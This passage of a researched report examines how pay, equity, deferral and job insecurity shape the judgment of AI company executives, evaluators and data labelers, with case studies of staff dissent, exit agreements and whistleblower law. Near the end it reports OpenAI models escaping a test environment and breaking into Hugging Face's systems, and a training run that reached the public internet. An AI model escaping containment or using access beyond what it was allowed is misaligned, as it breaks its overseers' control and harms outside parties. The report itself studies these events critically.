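The study is also limited as evidence about conduct because it measures what investors expected, not what executives did. The share price falls emerged only after statistical adjustment, and a simple average for the same companies showed no significant change. The proportion of chief executives with relatively large debts owed to them also depends heavily on the method. A 2009 draft, with 231 companies, put it at 45%. An earlier result from Sundaram and Yermack, which Wei and Yermack cite, is somewhat closer to conduct. Companies whose managers held a lot of inside debt were less likely to default, but such companies tend to be older and steadier anyway.

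Clawbacks have a more mixed record. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that adopted them before the law required it. Executives at these companies relied less on accounting judgments to inflate profits, a kind of manipulation that can lead to a restatement and so to a clawback. But they made more use of changes in real spending, such as cutting research to meet a profit target. Accounting rules allow such cuts, so they don't trigger a clawback. The total amount of manipulation did not fall. An AI company that took back pay only for false safety reports could see a similar shift, with staff reporting every test accurately but running fewer of the tests likely to go badly. The result may not hold for companies that the law now requires to have clawbacks, since those that adopted them voluntarily may differ from the rest.

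Regulators have required banks to defer pay. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show why this can make a bank less safe. Shareholders decide how to pay the manager, and they want more risk than society does because they expect the government to bail the bank out. A law that delays bonuses doesn't change that preference, but it does change how much shareholders must pay the manager to work carefully, and they may respond by accepting less careful work.

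As a simplified example, suppose a manager will do the minimum for a bonus worth $100,000 to her today and will manage risk carefully for one worth $500,000. Careful work is worth an extra $600,000 to the shareholders, so they pay the additional $400,000. A new law then delays all bonuses by five years. If the manager discounts later money by 10% a year and the shareholders don't discount it at all, the bonuses must grow to about $161,000 and $805,000 to be worth the same to her. Careful work now costs the shareholders an additional $644,000, which is more than it is worth to them, so they pay only for the minimum.

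The example leaves out the benefit of waiting, which is that the bank learns more about the manager's work before it pays her. In the full model, a delay slightly longer than the bank would have chosen makes the manager more careful if she has good job offers elsewhere, because the bank then can't cut her total pay. If she has no such offers, the effect depends on how quickly evidence of bad risk management comes to light. But past some point, a longer delay always makes her less careful.

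Hoffmann and colleagues also found that a compulsory clawback on bonuses adds nothing to deferral. A bank that has to wait before paying a bonus will already make it depend on survival until then. If the manager has good offers elsewhere, the bank can also replace some of the bonus with salary, which the clawback doesn't cover. To have an effect, the clawback would have to cover salary too.

These results come from a model rather than from data on banks, so they don't show whether four years is too long or seven years too short. The model also assumes a manager whose work affects whether the whole bank survives, which describes an AI company's chief executive better than an evaluator. For an evaluator, the shift from bonus to salary might even be welcome. If a law made deferred bonuses so expensive that the company paid her a plain salary instead, it would achieve what supporters of cash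 pay want, but it would also remove the penalty for careless work.

### Risk officers and audit committees

Nearly all this research is about people who run companies. It is relevant to AI oversight where the person who runs the company also decides which models are safe to release. There is far less research on people whose main job is to check others, and it suggests giving them high standing and no shares.

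Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. They scored each one on the strength and independence of its risk management. The score includes whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior that officer was, and how the officer's total pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored well in 2006 were less exposed to very large losses in 2007 and 2008.

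Cautious banks may be more willing to appoint powerful risk officers, so Ellul and Yerramilli followed the banks from 2000 to 2008 and compared each bank with itself as its risk management became stronger or weaker. Stronger risk management still went with lower risk, even after they allowed for the chief executive's incentives. But a bank that became more cautious for other reasons might have promoted its risk officer at the same time, so stronger risk management may not have caused the lower risk.

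The score combines pay with rank and other signs of authority, so it can't show how much pay matters by itself. A risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive may be better at the job, or may be harder for colleagues to ignore. The finding supports paying overseers well, as both the bank rules and the 2024 cash proposal recommend. But because total pay includes equity, the finding can't settle whether to pay them in cash or shares.

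An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditors, and many companies pay them partly in stock. In *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?*, Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009) had students play committee members in a laboratory market under three kinds of pay. Some received no stock. Others received stock that gave them the same interests as current shareholders, who gain from a high price now, and the rest received stock that gave them the same interests as future shareholders, who gain from buying at a low price.

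Students with the current shareholders' incentives preferred reports that made the company look too good, while those with the future shareholders' incentives preferred reports that made it look too bad. The students without stock were the most objective. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the form of pay made no detectable difference, perhaps because the agents already had a client to favor. Pay may therefore matter most for overseers who don't already identify with the company.

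Students playing for small sums are a poor substitute for directors with reputations and legal duties. But the experiment avoids the main problem with the executive studies, because the researchers chose who received stock. It also shows that postponing an overseer's stake can replace one bias with the opposite one. An AI company that paid its evaluators in shares they couldn't sell for five years might get more warnings, including some that the evidence didn't justify. If the company instead promised evaluators a fixed sum of deferred cash, which they would lose only for careless work, they would have no reason to want the share price to move either way.

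## How pay shapes the work of data labelers

Data labelers usually own no shares, so they already have the kind of pay that supporters of the cash proposal want for evaluators. But many can't count on having work next week, and that insecurity can distort their judgments even when they own no shares.

### From the AI company's budget to the labeler's pay

AI companies usually buy labels from contractors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit the workers, set their rates and decide how many tasks to offer them. Contractors may also hire through other firms. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose workers rate answers for Google, employs some of them directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union for Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Contractors have more work to offer when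 AI companies have more money to spend on data, but the work can disappear within days when a company changes its plans.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer it calls Katya, who feared retaliation if she gave her real name. After AI took over much of her marketing work, she joined a Mercor project and agreed to put monitoring software on her computer. She and several hundred others wrote questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Managers called the customer "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. When Mercor offered her another job on a Sunday evening, with a briefing 45 minutes after she signed, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

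A contractor can also cut labelers' pay, whatever the quality of their work, by ending a project and offering similar work for less. In November 2025, Mercor told thousands of people that their project, Musen, was closing and offered them places on a new one at $16 an hour instead of $21, a cut of almost a quarter, according to Business Insider reporting recounted in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025).

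In 2023, some of the contract workers who reviewed answers from Google's chatbot Bard earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Two years later, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers, who reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for that time. Eight unpaid hours a week would reduce the median worker's effective wage to less than $12 an hour. The survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, so it may have attracted the least satisfied workers.

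Experts can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. On December 4, 2026, Surge AI's median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour, while a competitor, Volga Partners, offered $24, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. AI companies need experts because no program can conclusively check whether a legal argument is good, as one can check whether code runs. Experts therefore write criteria for good work, and a mistake in one criterion can affect every answer later graded with it.

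An expert can be highly paid without depending much on the contractor if she could earn nearly as much elsewhere. An attorney who earns $400 an hour from Mercor and could earn $350 from clients risks only $50 an hour by objecting to a bad instruction, while a writer with no other job risks all her income.

### When careless work pays better

Per-task pay rewards speed. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a research project on training models with human feedback, paid crowd workers 25 cents to compare two answers. At the expected pace of about one comparison a minute, they would earn about $15 an hour. A worker who took two minutes per comparison would earn $7.50 an hour, and one who took 30 seconds would earn $30.

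Audits can discourage rushing if they are frequent enough or carry a large enough penalty. In the example below, a task pays $1, the contractor audits 5% of tasks, and a labeler loses $10 if an audit finds careless work.

| | Careless work | Careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Tasks per hour | 30 | 10 |
| Hourly pay before penalties | $30 | $10 |
| Expected penalties per hour | $15 | $0 |
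| Hourly pay after penalties | $15 | $10 |

Careless work still pays 50% more than careful work. To reverse that, the contractor would have to audit more than 6.7% of tasks or raise the penalty above $13.33. These thresholds assume that the auditor always recognizes careless work. If the task is to choose the better of two answers, a labeler who picks at random will agree with the auditor about half the time, so the contractor would have to audit more than 13% of tasks.

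An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing. At $15 an hour, a careful label costs the contractor $1.50, compared with 50 cents for a careless one after penalties. If the customer can't tell careful labels from careless ones, the contractor therefore has a reason to keep paying by the task.

Time limits can turn an hourly wage back into per-task pay. If a task takes six minutes to do carefully but the contractor pays for only three, a labeler on $15 an hour effectively earns $7.50. Among the surveyed workers who had time estimates, more than half thought the estimates were often too short for accurate work. In a California lawsuit, workers accused Scale AI of docking their pay when tasks ran over its estimates, taking periodic screenshots of their computers and moving them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a court gave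 the settlement preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. In October 2026, Euronews reported in *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* that Scale again faced accusations of spying on AI trainers.

### Guessing what the client wants

Many contractors score labelers by comparing their answers with a reference answer. Suppose a labeler choosing between two replies to a medical question thinks the cautious one is better, but sees a 70% chance that the reference answer is the friendlier one. If a match is worth $2 to her in bonuses and future work, choosing the friendlier reply is worth $1.40 on average and choosing the cautious one is worth 60 cents, so she loses 80 cents on average by giving her honest opinion.

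When the company only wants labelers to apply its guidelines consistently, guessing the answer it expects does little harm. But if the guidelines miss a danger, labelers may be the first to notice, and their scores will suffer if they act on it.

Labelers could object to the guidelines instead, but insecure work makes objecting expensive. At the survey's median pay and hours, a labeler earns $435 a week. If an objection takes half an hour of unpaid time and carries a 5% risk of losing four weeks' work, it costs her about $95 on average, or more than six hours' pay. She may not know which company would receive the objection. Many labelers, like outside red-teamers, also sign confidentiality agreements that can make it risky to go to the press or a regulator.

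A dispute at GlobalLogic shows how raters might learn to keep quiet. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of Google raters, circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. According to a complaint described in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025), the company then banned talk of wages from its internal forums and fired him for starting such conversations. In a recording that the union released, a manager encouraged staff to share memes but not anything that "feels negative". The dispute was about wages rather than model safety, but a rater who has seen a colleague lose his job after complaining about pay may hesitate to raise other concerns too.

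### Experiments with bonuses and hidden tests

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 online workers to find 20 typing errors in an article for 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. Those offered this bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those offered none. Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally did just as well, but the conditional bonus cost less because not everyone earned it.

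The workers seem to have treated even their basic pay as conditional. When the researchers guaranteed it to anyone who found a single error, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors. Giving labelers more security may lead some to put in less effort if nobody checks their work.

Bonuses also helped only with tasks that people could do better by trying harder. They improved proofreading and spotting differences between pictures, but made no clear difference to transcribing heavily accented speech, where spending more time wasn't associated with better results. A bonus may likewise do little for a labeler who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer about chemistry. In the 2025 survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for.

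Clear instructions may improve labelers' accuracy more than bonuses do. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly gave 307 people precise rules, incomplete rules or vague standards for labeling images, and offered some of them a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of £4.50. People with precise rules were 14% more accurate than those with vague standards, while the bonus raised accuracy by 3%. Rules were also the cheaper way to improve accuracy. But precise rules can lead labelers to reproduce the rule-writer's mistakes more consistently, so labelers still need a way to challenge the rules.

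*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines labeling for language models, where there is often no correct answer, and studies the use of hidden test questions that do have known answers. In its mathematical model, a labeler receives a bonus if her answers to these questions pass a test. Effort beyond the pass mark earns her nothing, so she cuts back until she only just expects to pass. With ten test questions, she might aim well above the mark in case of bad luck, but with a thousand, luck matters less and she can aim just above it. Adding test questions therefore improves the company's results much more slowly than it would if her effort were fixed.

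In an experiment with 90 people, Liu and colleagues found that realistic hidden questions separated accurate labelers from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The experiment didn't compare kinds of pay, so it doesn't show whether a bonus would have made anyone more careful.

Good test questions need answers that almost everyone agrees on, but overseers are most useful when the answer is unclear. A labeler can pass every hidden test and still guess on the difficult cases. The researchers also used an AI model trained to predict human preferences to help choose their questions, picking those where the model was most certain. A company that did this without human checks could penalize labelers for disagreeing with the model, even when the model was wrong.

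In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether a labeler agrees with her own earlier answers rather than with an expert's. She then has less reason to guess what the client wants, although someone who always chose the longer answer could pass without reading either one. In their model, pay that rises steadily with measured quality also works better for the company than a pass-or-fail bonus. Once there are many checks, quadrupling their number cuts the company's loss from not being able to see how hard labelers work to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to about half with a single bonus.

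Two other approaches avoid relying on a reference answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows people answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to the judgments of people who tend to prefer the better model's answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests paying labelers through older schemes that can encourage honest opinions even when nobody knows the right answer. One of them, Bayesian truth serum, asks people to predict how others will answer, then rewards opinions that turn out to be more common than predicted. Simply rewarding labelers for agreeing with the majority would encourage them to hide unusual opinions, including correct warnings about problems everyone else missed.

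Some labelers may care more about influencing the model than about money. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that under an existing training method, a single labeler who exaggerates her preferences to steer a model can, in the worst case, make it almost arbitrarily bad for everyone. Without further assumptions, any method that removes the incentive to exaggerate can also perform poorly. With ten labelers, its worst-case result would be at most a tenth as good as the best possible one. Better pay wouldn't remove that incentive for labelers who want influence.

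### From bad labels to a worse model

None of these experiments measured how a pay scheme affected a trained model. That effect is hard to trace because companies combine the work of many labelers with data from other sources. *How Humans Help LLMs* calls the finished model's performance a delayed and noisy measure of any one labeler's effort.

There is better evidence that bad labels lead to a worse model. In a simulation, *AlpacaFarm* reversed up to 35% of the labels and used the resulting data to train reward models, which predict what people will prefer. The reversed labels accounted for most of a problem called overoptimization, in which a system gets higher scores from the reward model while people would like its answers less. Error rates above 20% are common in real preference data, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite. But nobody knows how many of these errors come from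 pay rather than tiredness, confusion or honest disagreement.

Labelers who make random careless mistakes may do less damage than labelers who guess what the client wants. If nine labelers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all nine make the same guess about what the client wants, their majority answer is no more accurate than one labeler's answer.

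An experiment could test whether the way labelers are paid affects the models trained on their labels. Researchers could have one group of labelers compare 20,000 pairs of answers at 25 cents each, and another compare the same pairs for $15 an hour with no time limit. They would train one model on each set of labels, then ask independent experts to judge both models without knowing which was which. If the hourly group took three minutes per pair, both sets of labels would together cost about $20,000.

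### Remedies for people who own no shares

Unlike an executive with shares, a labeler has no general financial reason to want a model released. She may even fear its success, since 36% of the surveyed workers believed they were training AI to replace them.

The remedies for executives don't suit labelers. Labelers have no shares to sell, and deferring part of a $15 wage would hurt people who need the money for rent and give the contractor another payment it could cancel. Their pay should instead let them work carefully without losing income and raise objections safely.

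Hourly pay would do the first if it covered waiting time and if any time limits allowed for careful work. But like the constant income in Tirole's model, it gives a labeler no financial reason to work hard, and Ho and colleagues' experiment suggests keeping some checks. Reviewers could look at her reasons on difficult tasks instead of only counting matches, and correct her before they cut her pay.

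Paid time for objections would not cost much. One hour a week for all of GlobalLogic's roughly 1,800 Google raters would cost about $1.4 million a year at $15 an hour. A secure contract could also promise four weeks' pay to anyone whose project ended early, which would be about $1,740 for a worker with the survey's median pay and hours. That payment would remove most of the $95 expected cost of objecting, unless the contractor could avoid it by claiming the worker was dismissed for misconduct.

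Labelers also need a way to report problems directly to the AI company, because the contractor may not want to pass on complaints about a customer's instructions. Confidentiality agreements should allow such reports, and the company could send copies to its outside evaluators. AI companies could require all this in their contracts. However, Google responded to the GlobalLogic complaint by saying that Hitachi employed the workers and was responsible for their working conditions.

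Lawsuits may win some of these protections. A case filed in May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers as independent contractors (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Employees generally have a right to a minimum wage and overtime, which independent contractors lack. Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Even if the workers win, the ruling might not protect someone who objected to a guideline, since employers can lay off employees when a project ends.

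AI systems now do part of the labeling, and companies mix their labels with human ones. An AI system isn't paid, so it has no financial reason to rush or to please a contractor. But human pay can still affect its labels, because its judgments come partly from earlier human labels, and people write its instructions and check samples of its work. A labeler paid by the task may also save time by secretly asking a chatbot for the answer, which gives the company another AI label when it paid for a human opinion. If a few people check a system that labels millions of answers, their pay and job security matter more than those of any single labeler today, because one fault they are afraid to report could affect all of its labels.

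## What AI company staff did when money and safety conflicted

The best-known conflicts between money and safety at AI companies are cases in which somebody spoke up, resigned or stopped work, because people who keep quiet leave no public trace. A labeler might not object to a bad guideline, for example, or an evaluator might decide not to report a fault. In several of the best-known cases, a good deal of money was at stake.

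### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Three of the four, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, held no equity in OpenAI. The fourth, the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, did hold equity.

When Altman was dismissed, OpenAI was arranging a tender offer that valued it at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. An employee whose equity had been worth $1 million could hope to sell it for almost $3 million. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and the tender offer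 went ahead.

Employees had an obvious reason to sign, since they might not be able to sell their equity unless the directors gave in. Threatening to leave also carried little risk for them, because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs.

But money can't easily explain the first night's resignations. Victor and Efrati reported in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* that three researchers quit within hours of the dismissal, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. One of them, Aleksander Madry, led a team that evaluated potential risks from AI. Resigning probably cost them unvested equity, so loyalty to Altman or anger at the directors is a better explanation. Later signatories also had reasons besides money. The directors never gave staff a detailed account of what Altman had done, and anyone who didn't sign risked standing out among colleagues who had.

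Sutskever signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. He said he regretted his part in the dismissal and had never meant to harm OpenAI. He had a fortune to protect, but by then almost the whole company was also preparing to leave.

The staff may not have thought they were choosing money over safety. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused Altman's dismissal. But Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A director who owns no shares can consider that possibility more easily than an employee who is about to sell $3 million worth.

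### Exit agreements that put vested equity at risk

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Unlike ordinary vesting, these agreements let OpenAI threaten people's earned equity even after they left.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, around 85% of his family's wealth. After the press reported that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of former staff who didn't sign, Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested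 equity. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

This is the clearest known case of an AI company using equity to discourage criticism, because the threat was written into the contracts. The number of people it silenced is much harder to know, because some who signed may have had no criticism to make and so lost nothing by signing.

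OpenAI's reversal is a rough test because it removed the same financial threat from many people at once. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking AI companies to allow criticism about risk. The Hill quoted their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees filed a brief in a lawsuit over the company's plan to restructure.

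Those are small numbers for a company that had employed many hundreds of people. Most former staff may have had little to criticize, or they may have kept quiet for reasons the reversal didn't change, such as confidentiality agreements, hopes of another job in the industry or the value of the shares they still held. Six of the 13 people who signed the June letter did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The exit agreements applied only to people who had left, so the four were probably more worried about their jobs.

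Other staff criticized OpenAI as they left. Jan Leike, who co-led its Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. OpenAI dissolved the team, which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. Leike joined Anthropic the same month. People who resign from one AI company over safety can often find a job at another, with new equity, so resigning may cost them less than it seems to.

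### What whistleblower law protects

When OpenAI's exit agreements became public, no American law specifically protected people who reported dangers from AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, now protects some employees who report them. It also bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to prevent protected reports. Other whistleblower laws cover certain AI companies or kinds of wrongdoing.

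| Law | Whom it protects | Which reports | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, reported to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company | A right to sue over retaliation and recover legal fees |
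| Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | Staff of listed companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders, reported to a manager, a federal agency or Congress | Reinstatement and back pay |
| Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | People who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | An award of 10% to 30% of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Workers, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act, reported internally or to an authority, and publicly in limited cases | Protection from retaliation |

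SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

The law has large gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so many serious faults fall below the threshold. It may not cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety, and it doesn't cover contract labelers. It also doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people employees may report to.

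SB 53 also doesn't address an overseer's shares. It can limit the harm to her career if she reports a fault, but the evaluator in the earlier example would still lose $120,000.

The Dodd-Frank awards could outweigh both. If the SEC collected a $50 million penalty from an AI company for misleading investors about its safety, the person who reported it could receive $5 million to $15 million. However, the award might take years to arrive and is available only if the company broke securities law. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also made staff waive their right to such awards.

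Anthropic's IPO may help staff who face this conflict. Once the company was listed, Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections applied to them, and its published statements about safety became statements to shareholders. An employee who knows that such a statement is false now has a stronger legal position than before, though she may also lose more if the share price falls.

### Brockman's journal and Musk's lawsuit

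Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, sued the company, Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. Researchers rarely see a leader's private notes about money, but the lawsuit made some public.

In 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing over whether to create a for-profit company, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk. At the trial in 2026, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion. Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion.

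Brockman's journal is good evidence that he was thinking about personal wealth while helping to decide OpenAI's structure. He wrote it for himself, so it is harder to dismiss than a public statement. But it doesn't show that the prospect of wealth changed his decision. OpenAI needed far more money for computing than donors were offering, so it had a reason to create a for-profit company even if its founders didn't want to be rich. Musk's lawyers also chose which entries to emphasize. And the decision was about raising money rather than whether a model was safe.

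Musk's motives are also open to doubt. OpenAI says that during the 2017 negotiations he wanted majority ownership and control of the for-profit company and said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars.

In May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted its verdict, and Musk said he would appeal. The case was decided on timing, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders had put their own wealth ahead of the charity's purpose.

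### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He was building models rather than overseeing them, but he gave up money to publicly judge their safety.

In his statement, Coxon said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the stakes to heart. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the stakes but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He wrote that executives and senior researchers tried to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more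 capable.

Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first equity after six. If he had a $2 million grant that vested evenly over four years, two more months would have earned him shares worth $250,000. Someone mainly interested in the money would probably have waited.

Money is a poor explanation for what Coxon said. He still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked for more than two and a half years, but he criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic and called for measures that would probably lower the value of his remaining shares. If he had attacked only Anthropic, a skeptic might have discounted the criticism because he had a financial interest in a competitor. The equity may have made it easier for him to resign, and he may have valued the attention. His posts reached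 more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. His resignation is therefore not evidence that anyone there has approved an unsafe model for money. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake.

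Another Anthropic researcher had similar fears but planned to keep working on safety at the company, hoping to make extinction less likely. In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, the researcher wrote that many staff at AI companies desperately wanted to slow down and that no method could yet robustly align AI. Money may make staying easier, since people who stay keep their salaries and continue to vest equity. But a safety researcher can more plausibly believe that their work reduces the danger than someone in Coxon's job could, so both might have chosen as they did even without equity.

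### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In early August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

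OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had been very costly and had caused major delays. It estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These measures would be hard to explain if leaders at AI companies cared only about releasing the next model quickly.

But a pause can also be good business. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits and new regulation and made investors nervous. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). An executive with a large stake in OpenAI could have supported the pause for any of these reasons. The pause was also short. On September 1, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, with its most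 powerful cyber capabilities initially limited to trusted testers.

The second pause began after September 20, when a model in training gained access to the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. OpenAI said in a November post on managing AI risk that the pause lasted until October 1.

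OpenAI had already written down why it considered the training safe, including the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Once that turned out to be false, it was hard to argue that the run should continue. Written assumptions may protect an overseer's judgment from her financial interests, because she commits to them before she knows what stopping will cost. They work less well for dangers nobody thought to write down.

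Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic can't show whether a chief executive's equity explains the companies' different positions on a pause. OpenAI's chief executive has no equity in the company, while Anthropic's has about $20 billion. A few days before OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But the companies were responding to different incidents: OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment, while Anthropic's had received internet access by mistake. The companies also had different models, safeguards and histories.

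### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, the day the second pause ended, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which was auditing the incident from outside. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programs.

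OpenAI and the dismissed employees disagree about the reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company accused all three of a pattern of misconduct in handling information but gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI told him it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

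In a joint letter, the three wrote that the dismissals had made current employees "afraid to speak". They also worried that OpenAI would use the dispute to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI told Huo that it had not abandoned its safety commitments. Nothing suggests that the three employees' pay caused the dispute.

In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. AI companies have reason to protect secrets, because some leaks could help competitors or criminals. But staff often can't warn outsiders about a danger without revealing confidential information, and the company decides what is confidential. Someone outside management could review the evidence for such dismissals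 without publishing it.

### Staff dissent and Anthropic's IPO

Staff also speak as a group, sometimes with their employers' approval. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

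The letter shows that many staff were willing to publicly support a slowdown. It is weaker evidence of whether they would defy their employers, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers also asked for a framework covering the whole industry, which would leave each company's position relative to its competitors largely unchanged. An evaluator who asks her company to stop while its competitors continue threatens her colleagues' wealth much more directly.

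In November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Researchers told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

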